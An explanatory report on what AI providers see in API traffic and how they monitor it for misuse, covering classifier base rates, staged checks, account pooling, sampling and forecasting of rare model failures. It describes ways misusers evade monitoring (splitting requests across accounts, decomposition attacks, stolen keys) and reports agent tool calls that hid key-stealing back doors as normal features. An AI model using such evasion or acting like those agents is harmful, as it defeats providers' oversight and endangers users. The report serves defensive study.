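# What API customers send to language models, and how providers use it to watch for misuse

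## What API access is and what a provider can see

A language model API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model running on the provider's computers and get text back. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of language models sell access this way. The API customer, who holds the account and pays for the requests, may be one programmer, a hospital group or a start-up whose whole product adds little to another company's model. Many customers build products for other people. These end users use the model without an account at the provider, often without knowing which company's model it is.

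An API's traffic consists of the requests and responses that pass through it, together with the account and technical data attached to them. Most of this traffic is ordinary work, but some is misuse, including fraud, malicious code, sexual material involving children, and other things that providers' usage policies forbid. A provider that runs the model handles the text of every request and, in the usual set-up, could read any of it, but may know little about who wrote it or why.

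### One request from start to finish

Suppose an online shoe shop has a support assistant, and a shopper types a question about a late parcel. The question goes first to the shop's server, which builds a request and sends it to the provider with an API key, a long secret string that works like a password for the shop's account. Anthropic's *API overview* explains that each key belongs to an organisation, and each request runs in a workspace, a subdivision that customers use to keep projects separate.

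The body of the request contains the model's name, a limit on the answer's length and the text. The shop places a system prompt before the shopper's words. This is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the shopper, telling the model that it is serving a shoe shop and should stick to orders and returns. In the basic form of a chat request, the model retains nothing between turns, so the software resends the earlier conversation each time. The provider therefore receives a ten-turn conversation as ten overlapping requests.

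The model has no access to the shop's order book. If the request describes an order-lookup tool, the model can return a tool call, which is a short structured message with the tool's name and the order number. The shop's software runs the lookup and sends the result back in a second request, and the model then writes the reply that the shopper reads. Answering one question this way takes two requests, and the second gives the provider data from the shop's database. Other tools run on the provider's machines, and some belong to third parties. OpenAI warns in its data documentation that anything sent to an outside tool server falls under that third party's retention rules.

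An API response includes more than the model's answer. A sample response in Anthropic's developer documentation also contains a message ID, the model's name, the reason the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text). The response's headers add a unique ID for the request.

| Step | What the provider can log | What stays out of its view |
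| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection | Key, organisation, workspace, time, network address (usually that of the customer's server) | The end user's own device and address |
| System prompt | The full text | Whether the customer's description of the product is true |
| End user's input | The text, any files, earlier turns of the conversation | The person's identity, unless the text gives it away or the customer supplies it |
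| Tool call | The tool's name, the values passed to it, the result sent back | Whatever else the customer's tool did |
| Response | The text, stop reason, token counts, request ID | What anyone does with the text afterwards |

Each provider's policy determines how much of this it keeps. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and data computed from them, such as the outputs of classifiers (programs that score text for signs of a given kind of misuse). By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI judges it necessary to protect its services or a third party. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and responses after processing a request.

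### One account, many people

In a provider's own chat app, an account usually belongs to one person, and the provider writes the standing instructions itself. An API account may serve thousands of end users, whose requests all use the same key and come from the same few servers. A sudden change in what the account sends could mean that the customer has launched a new feature, or that one end user has started doing something alarming.

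Much API traffic is also automated. Anthropic offers a separate batch service, at half the usual price, for large volumes of requests that can wait. A customer might use it to sort a million product reviews overnight. High volume and activity at odd hours might look suspicious in a chat account, but they are normal in API traffic.

The purpose of a request is even harder to determine. A request for twenty convincing messages in which a bank asks people to confirm their passwords could come from a fraudster or from a firm that trains staff to recognise fraud. The end user's text may be identical in both cases. The difference may appear only in the system prompt, which a dishonest customer can falsify.

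Providers have tried to recover some of the lost detail by asking customers to label their end users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable string for each user, made by hashing a username or email address (scrambling it so that the original is hard to recover). For visitors who have not logged in, a customer can send a session ID. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's account repeatedly crosses a high threshold, OpenAI first returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the customer's access to the model, usually after seven days. When a customer sends identifiers, OpenAI can block the single end user instead.

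The scheme has obvious gaps. OpenAI does not require the identifiers, and they carry over from one of its APIs to another only if the customer sends the same value to both. A blocked user who can open a second account with the customer gets a new identifier. A customer running the fraud itself can invent as many users as it likes.

The person sending requests may not be the account holder, since a thief with a working key looks exactly like the customer at the moment of connection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of enterprise customers, and that such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic was announcing a monitoring product at the time and gave no count of such cases.

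### Access through a cloud company or a reseller

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, not directly from the developer. What the developer can see then depends on who operates the service. AWS, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models in two ways. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates that platform itself and processes the data, including customers' prompts, on its own systems outside AWS's boundary. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for models from many developers, AWS runs the model and processes the data, so prompts do not ordinarily reach Anthropic's systems.

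What a model's developer can see of Bedrock traffic changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS ran automated classifiers over prompts and outputs, stored neither, and let no human review them. It might share anonymised classifier statistics with a model's developer, but no text. In June, according to AWS's *Data retention*, two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came with the condition that AWS share prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes the alarm among customers who had chosen Bedrock because model developers never saw their data. As of November, AWS itself keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days by default. Its staff may review what the classifiers flag,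 but it does not share the text with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Later that month, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

Microsoft likewise monitors the use of OpenAI's models on Azure through its own service, which uses content classifiers and looks for recurring patterns. If someone spreads a project across OpenAI's API, Azure and Bedrock, each of the three companies sees only part of it, and that part may be too little to raise concern.

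Some developers reach a provider through a reseller or a gateway. A gateway is a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever provider the developer has chosen. A developer using the gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company, connects with a Vercel key. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the developer can attach an opaque ID for each end user, and the gateway puts it in the field that each provider expects. If one provider fails and the gateway switches to another, it sends the ID there too. Without such an ID, the provider has no direct way to tell the developer's end users apart.

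### What traffic analysis is for

Providers use traffic in three ways. The most familiar is catching known misuse, where the provider builds a classifier for breaches of an existing rule and traces flagged requests to accounts. The second is discovering misuse that nobody foresaw and for which no rule or classifier yet exists. This requires someone to notice a strange pattern, read examples and decide what they represent. The third is checking whether safeguards work, by comparing what people do before and after a new limit, or with and without it.

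These uses require different records. A provider can run a classifier on each request as it arrives and keep only the score. Discovery usually requires some of the original text, or at least a good description of it, because nobody knew beforehand which scores to compute. Checking a safeguard requires comparable figures over time, and the result can be misleading if the safeguard only moves misuse to where the provider can't see it.

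### History: the GPT-3 API, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI opened its first commercial API in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3, a text-generating model far weaker than today's. One reason OpenAI gave for selling access instead of publishing the model was that it could not predict how people would use GPT-3, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. At first, it admitted developers from a waiting list and reviewed their apps before they went live. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, when by its own count the platform had tens of thousands of developers.

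Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described the misuse the company had found. OpenAI reported that it had designed its rules and detection mainly for influence operations, in which a government or group floods public debate with misleading political text, and for malicious software written with Codex, its model for code. It went on to stop hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some kinds of misuse, and others were more common than it had expected. OpenAI adapted its detection to the cases it found and built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

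Traffic also led OpenAI to reconsider one of its safeguards. It had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot with longer text, OpenAI found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and it came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. Its current advice to customers still lists limits on output length among the ways to reduce misuse, but gives no figures. That advice can be consistent with the pilot's result, since a narrow limit inside one product is different from a cap on all customers.

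The 2022 account has no figures beyond "hundreds" either, and it covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected. Medical spam is repetitive and easy to recognise, but a competent influence operation that sent short, unremarkable posts through several accounts might have left no trace that OpenAI's staff knew how to look for. The account is therefore good evidence that the forecasts had missed whole categories of misuse, but weak evidence that the feared categories were rare. OpenAI closed the account by asking what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

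The best-documented case of unexpected use in those years involved Latitude, a Utah start-up that ran AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. The game moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that it had more than 20,000 players a day, all of whom used GPT-3 as end users of this one customer. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but had exempted Latitude. In the spring of 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI found players whose input led the game to generate sexual stories involving children, and OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

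The two companies give different accounts of the discovery. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of such stories itself, because players were publishing them, and approached OpenAI. It adds that OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material. If so, the episode is a clear case of discovery in the sense above, because the conduct came to light before the rule existed.

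Utah Business reports that Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April 2021 without telling its players. They found out when innocent stories set it off, and some complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". Latitude says it had to choose between hurriedly writing its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would have ruled out much of the sex and fantasy violence that its players expected. Its automated system banned some people by mistake. Latitude's moderators also read players' private stories to stay within OpenAI's terms. The prominence of this practice in the company's apology suggests that it angered players more than the false alarms did. Latitude stopped the practice in August 2021.

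Some of the banned players had not written the offending passages. Latitude had given GPT-3 extra training on a collection of adventure stories, and community members found unsafe material there. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had the same fault. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, agrees in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that users began some of the sexual scenes and the AI began others. Reading a log of both prompts and responses in order can help show who began a scene, but counting flagged stories per account cannot.

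During the same weeks, a player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, downloaded several hundred thousand of them and searched a sample of 188,000. Words suggesting sexual content appeared in 31 percent of the sample. This keyword count includes stories about consenting adults, which Latitude allowed, so it doesn't measure the rate of misuse. Players learned from the leak that strangers, as well as moderators, could read their stored stories.

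The settlement came in mid-August. In an announcement quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude told players that a request that tripped OpenAI's filter would no longer stop the game. Latitude's own models would answer it instead. Players got fewer interruptions but slower responses on the diverted requests. Because OpenAI's GPT-3 no longer answered those requests, the number of forbidden stories it generated could have fallen steeply even if players wrote the same things as before.

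## Why rare misuse is hard to find: the statistics

When misuse makes up a tiny part of the traffic, even a good classifier raises far more false alarms than true ones, just as a good test does when screening for a rare disease. This limits whom a provider can act against and makes misuse hard to count.

### From error rates to precision

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are misuse. Recall is the share of misuse that a classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are misuse. Medical writers call recall "sensitivity", and their "specificity" is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

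Bayes' rule connects these quantities. The chance that a random request is misuse and gets a flag is recall × prevalence. The chance that it is innocent and gets a flag is false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence). Every flag comes from one source or the other, so:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are misuse. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of those 100, along with about 10,000 innocent requests. Its precision is about 0.9%, because only 90 of the 10,090 flagged requests are misuse. A reviewer who checks every flagged request therefore reads about 111 innocent ones for each real case.

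Better recall hardly improves precision. If the classifier caught all 100 cases, precision would only reach 1%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. Axelsson made this point about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of overlooking how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson also cited research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggests that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

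The effect can surprise people who know the formula. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected when it ran on a live stream of commands from many clients. They traced the excess to the low base rate of malicious commands, and they advise against turning such a detector's output directly into alerts.

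Laboratory tests often hide the problem because researchers use test sets with a much higher share of misuse than real traffic. If half the test requests were misuse, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, but warns that both can mislead when the test data inflate prevalence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) instead caps false alarms at 10% of innocent conversations and reports recall at that limit, which does not depend on prevalence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5% limit. These limits work for comparing detectors, but at 10 million requests a day, a 5% limit would allow 500,000 false alarms.

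### Adding a second check

A provider can send the flagged requests through another, more careful check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

| | Misuse | Innocent | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The combined recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* recommends the same arrangement for tropical diseases, with a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one. The second test can be slow or expensive because few people need it.

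Screening in stages can save money even when one good model could do the whole job. *Escalate or Close* (2026) put the cost of screening 10 million web requests a day for attacks at about $93,000 a year with one language model and $614,000 with another. In one test, simple rules passed only the most suspicious fifth of the traffic to the cheaper model. Recall on recent attacks fell from 98% to 73%, because the rules let some attacks through without sending them to the model. The loss can be smaller. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which the first stage was a probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The combined system achieved most of the performance of a language-model classifier for little more than the cost of the probe.

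The 45% in the table is based on the assumption that the classifier and the second check make errors independently. This means an innocent request that sets off the classifier is no more likely than any other innocent request to set off the second check.

### Estimating how much misuse there is

A provider may want to measure the total amount of misuse, to see whether it is growing or whether a new safeguard has reduced it. The flag rate alone is a poor guide to that total, since in the example it is about 0.1%, a hundred times the true prevalence.

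Epidemiologists correct for this with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the flag rate as recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) and solving for prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flag rate is 0.100899% and specificity is 99.9%, so the numerator is 0.000899%. Dividing by the denominator, 0.899, gives 0.001%, which is the correct answer.

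The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, and the two are nearly equal. Suppose the provider believes the false-alarm rate is 0.100%. If it is really 0.101%, the error of 0.001 percentage points is as large as the prevalence itself, and the estimate comes out at 2.1 per 100,000, more than twice the truth. If it is really 0.099%, the estimate falls below zero.

Nobody is likely to measure a false-alarm rate that precisely by hand. Under the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, reviewers would have to check about 12 million innocent requests to make the standard error from estimating the false-alarm rate as small as the prevalence. Their worked example is also imprecise, even though it concerns a much more common condition. Among 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 5.3% tested positive, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7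 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, largely because the estimate of specificity is based on only 32 people without HIV.

Platforms that moderate users' posts have the same difficulty. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to forbidden content. They calculate that when the prevalence and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the API example, the false-alarm rate is 99% of the measured prevalence, so the provider needs the correction but can't trust the result.

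The correction also fails when a detector misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of a transaction assistant and flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula returns zero or a negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when recall and specificity sum to barely more than 1, meaning the detector hardly does better than chance.

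### Choosing what people should read

Human reviewers can avoid the classifier's errors by judging requests themselves, provided their own judgements are reliable. In a simple random sample, every request has the same chance of selection, and the share of misuse in the sample estimates the share in the traffic. If 1 request in 100,000 is misuse, a sample of 10,000 contains none nine times out of ten. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. To estimate the rate to within 20%, they would have to read nearly 10 million, which is the whole day's traffic.

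Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose the groups are flagged and unflagged requests. Reviewers who read 2,000 of the 10,090 flagged requests would find about 18 real cases, compared with an average of 0.02 if they read 2,000 requests chosen at random from all traffic. Scaling up the 18 gives an estimate of about 90 real cases in the whole flagged group, and this calculation doesn't require an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

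The unflagged group contains only 10 cases among almost 10 million requests, so reviewers who read 2,000 of them will almost certainly find none. Finding none shows, with 95% confidence, only that the group contains fewer than about 15,000 cases. Reviewers can therefore measure precision fairly well but learn almost nothing about recall. A provider that reads only flagged requests could miss an entire kind of misuse while the number of cases it finds stays steady and plausible.

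Dividing content into more groups makes better use of reviewers' time. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sorting comments into several groups by classifier score and having people label a random sample from each. Because a person makes every final decision, a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Pinterest sets each item's chance of selection according to its views and risk score, with higher values of either raising the chance. A small minimum keeps low-scoring items in the draw. The analysts then weight each selected item by the inverse of its chance, so an item with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000 items. Dobi and colleagues report that samples drawn with risk scores contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In their simulation, favouring high scores too strongly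 made the margin of error almost three times as wide as a moderate setting did. A violation with a very low score seldom enters such a sample, but it has a very large weight when it does.

### Pooling requests by account

Several weak signals from one account can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the 10 million daily requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each. Five of the accounts belong to misusers, who disguise their requests so well that the classifier has only a 10% chance of flagging each one. The chance of flagging an innocent request is still 0.1%. If the classifier judges each request separately, it flags about 10 of the 100 misuse requests, along with about 10,000 innocent ones.

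Now count flags per account. If each request has a flag probability q, independent of the others, the chance of at least two flags in 20 requests is:

1 − (1 − q)^20 − 20q(1 − q)^19

The chance of two or more flags is then about 61% for a misuser and 0.02% for an innocent user. Two or more flags are therefore over 3,000 times as likely on a misuser's account as on an innocent one, compared with 100 times for a flag on a single request. With a threshold of three flags, the provider would catch 32% of misusers and wrongly flag about one innocent account every two days. About three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to misusers, even though the classifier misses 90% of misuse requests.

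Medical statisticians have studied such rules for decades. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes screening programmes that call a person positive after at least k positive results in n tests, with k and n chosen to keep the rates of false positives and false negatives within set limits. An API provider can't set n, because customers decide how many requests to send. An innocent account that sends 2,000 requests a day has a 59% chance of two or more flags, so k has to rise with the number of requests.

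Pooling also takes time. In the example, a misuser's second flag comes at the 20th request on average. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that wait before responding to a signal, because responding to every signal is costly when hackers are rare. But Pramod and colleagues point out that some harm, such as data theft, can't be undone. Their benchmark therefore credits a monitor only if its first flag comes between the first harmful step and the end of the attack.

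A misuser can also weaken pooling by spreading requests across accounts. Twenty requests split evenly over ten accounts have less than a 10% chance of producing two flags on any one account. Other misusers break a harmful task into steps that look ordinary, which Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack. If each step is no more likely to raise a flag than an innocent request, counting flags doesn't help, and a person or program has to examine the steps together. A provider can count flags by keeping only a running total for each account, but to examine the steps together it needs some record of what they contained. That need is at the centre of the 2026 dispute over storing customers' requests.

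### When false alarms cluster

The pooling figures rest on the assumption that an innocent user's false alarms are independent of each other. This assumption fails for a legitimate security firm, whose staff write attack code to test their clients' defences and ask about new vulnerabilities all day. After one false alarm from such a firm, another is much more likely.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* shows how a legitimate request can be flagged. A defender asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability to check that a fix works, and by default the request triggers a warning about possible cybersecurity risk. In *Trusted access for cyber*, OpenAI acknowledges that its automated monitors may affect security professionals, and offers access to people who verify their identity.

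Suppose 500 of the 500,000 accounts belong to security firms, and the classifier flags 10% of their requests, the same share as for misusers. If the rate for everyone else falls slightly, to 0.09%, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, and a standard test of the classifier would show no change.

| Flags needed in 20 requests | Misusers caught, of 5 | Innocent accounts flagged if errors are independent | Innocent accounts flagged with 500 security firms |
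| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9,900 | 9,400 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 94 | 380 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 162 |

At a threshold of three flags, precision falls from about 74% to 1%. Raising the threshold further won't separate the firms from the misusers, because both groups have the same distribution of flags.

The second check has a similar problem. The security firms account for 1,000 of the 10,000 daily false alarms. If the check still flags half of these and 1% of the rest, 590 innocent requests remain beside the 81 real cases, and precision is 12% instead of 45%. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* gives a formula for two tests in series, in which dependence adds a covariance term to the product of the two false-alarm rates. When that product is only 0.001%, even a very small covariance can be much larger.

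Medical data show that errors in repeated tests can be strongly dependent. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed 1,299 patients without bowel cancer who took the same stool test twice. The first test was positive for 129 of them, and 63 of these tested positive again. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive twice. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* advises following a positive result with a different kind of test if one exists. For an API, a second classifier that checks the same text for the same signs is close to a repeat of the first. Evidence of who the customer is, or whether the target's owner has agreed to the security test, comes from outside the text, so its errors are more likely to be independent of the classifier's.

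A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the innocent traffic used to measure it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that, with attacks making up 2% of cases, one detector's precision was 12% when the innocent cases were ordinary but 4% when they were chosen to be difficult.

### Forecasting failures before they appear

Developers face a related problem before release, because a model that responds safely to all 1,000 prompts in a test may still produce something dangerous when it receives a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small samples. Their forecasts cover how a model responds to a given kind of prompt, but not how many people will send it.

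The method depends on measuring how close each prompt comes to producing the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that it refuses once may succeed on the ten-thousandth try. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate p for every test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. They extend the line to predict the highest p in a much larger set of prompts.

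In practice, −log₁₀ p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance, then −log₁₀ p has fallen by one third, from 6 to 4. Two more falls of one third give a chance of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

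To test this, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but it can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer.

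Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, which is 1 minus the product of each prompt's chance of not failing. A million prompts that each carry a one-in-a-million risk have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The researchers found that this total risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a failure.

A later method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated trials to estimate these probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, samples from this unsafe version, and reweights the results to estimate the original model's probabilities. The paper also shows how misleading a single trial can be. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the most likely answer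 was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but the model gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

The forecasts have a more basic weakness because they assume future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers adapt, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the forecast can be far too low when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Using real prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and repeating the forecast during deployment, which would let a developer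 correct it as new kinds of prompt arrive.

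## What providers' own counts show about ordinary use

A provider has to know what ordinary traffic looks like to recognise misuse. Several providers and gateways have published counts of what API customers ask for, how much of the work is automated and how traffic varies over a week. Most of this research is about the economy or the market for models and covers misuse only in passing, but the figures give a rough baseline of normal use.

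### An early breakdown from OpenAI

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at doing what people asked. To get examples of what customers wanted, OpenAI collected prompts from its API and had contractors sort them by type. Nearly half (45.6%) asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarising 4.2%. Only 8% asked the model to classify text, extract facts from it or answer questions about a supplied passage, all jobs that businesses often want done.

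The way the researchers chose prompts helps explain why that share is so low. The customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people try out OpenAI's models by hand, and none came from customers' finished products. The researchers also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and they took no more than 200 from any one user. These limits make sense for training a model, which learns little from a thousand copies of one request, but they give a poor picture of traffic. If a shop's software sent the same long instructions a million times a day with a different product name at the end, the sample might include only one of those requests, and the same would be true of a spammer's software.

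The categories also describe the form of a request but not its subject, so "generation" covers both a bedtime story and a fake product review.

### Code, office work and automation

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. It covered only the chat app until September 2025, when Anthropic added a million API transcripts from the previous month. Each transcript was a single prompt and its response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer exchange. Software labeled and grouped the transcripts so that Anthropic's researchers saw only totals. It matched each transcript to a task in O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks.

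It also sorted the transcripts by how people and the model divided the work. Anthropic counts a transcript as "automation" when someone hands over a whole task and sends back at most brief corrections, and as "augmentation" when someone works through a task with the model, learns from it or asks it to check something.

| August 2025 | Claude chat app | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | about 36% of use | 44% of use |
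| Education and library tasks | 12.3% of use | 3.6% of use |
| Arts and entertainment tasks | 8.2% of use | 5.2% of use |
| Automated use | about 50% | 77% |
| Types of task in which automation is the main pattern | 47% | 97% |

The subjects overlap a good deal, since coding is the most common subject on both sides. The two sides differ more in how much people delegate. Only 12% of API transcripts showed augmentation, which fits how businesses use an API, where software supplies the material, the model does the job and the result goes straight to a customer or another program.

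Anthropic also used the software to derive categories from the transcripts. Debugging web applications and resolving technical problems each made up about 6% of API traffic, marketing material 4.7%, and processing business and recruitment data 1.9%. Around 5% involved building and testing AI systems. This last group complicates monitoring because people who test whether a model is safe deliberately send it prompts that look harmful.

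According to Anthropic's January 2026 edition, API use had become more concentrated by November 2025, with the ten most common tasks accounting for 32% of it, up from 28% in August. Fixing software errors alone made up one record in ten. Office and administrative work had grown by three percentage points to 13%, which Anthropic attributes to businesses automating email, document processing and scheduling. Automation still dominated API use, but in the chat app augmentation had moved back ahead of automation, at 52% to 45%.

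The API's automation share then reversed direction and fell sharply in Anthropic's March 2026 edition, which is based on a week in February. Customers may have been delegating less, but the sample had also changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, had grown to a large part of the sampled API traffic. It splits one coding job into many small requests, and the labelling software counts each as a separate task. A provider that used the automation share to spot bots would therefore have been partly measuring the growth of its own coding agent.

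### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic uses "agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. A Claude model examined each call along with the system prompt and the conversation so far, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. Software grouped similar calls into clusters, and researchers compared the clusters' average scores.

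Software engineering accounted for nearly half of calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Most calls were low-risk. About 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls, and at that rate a provider handling 10 million calls a day would process 80,000 irreversible actions daily. Almost all of them could be harmless, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The estimate is also sensitive to labelling errors, because if the model wrongly marked just 0.4% of all calls as irreversible, half of the reported cases would be mistakes. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules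 kept its researchers from reading the calls.

Anthropic's manual checks showed that the model was nearly always right when it found no human in a call, but sometimes found one where there was none. The true figure for human involvement is therefore probably below 73%. Involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws, so it is not unusual for an agent to work on a difficult task without supervision.

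Anthropic believes that many of the calls in the highest-scoring clusters were evaluations, in which researchers put a model into a staged situation to see how it behaves, but it could not tell from the traffic which calls were real. One of these clusters, which averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, consisted of calls that installed back doors to steal API keys and disguised them as normal software features. Another involved stealing credentials, also under the guise of ordinary development. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades that some agents ordered ever took place. Other clusters near the top of the risk scale included retrieving patients' medical records and installing fixes on live websites, which people routinely do for good reasons.

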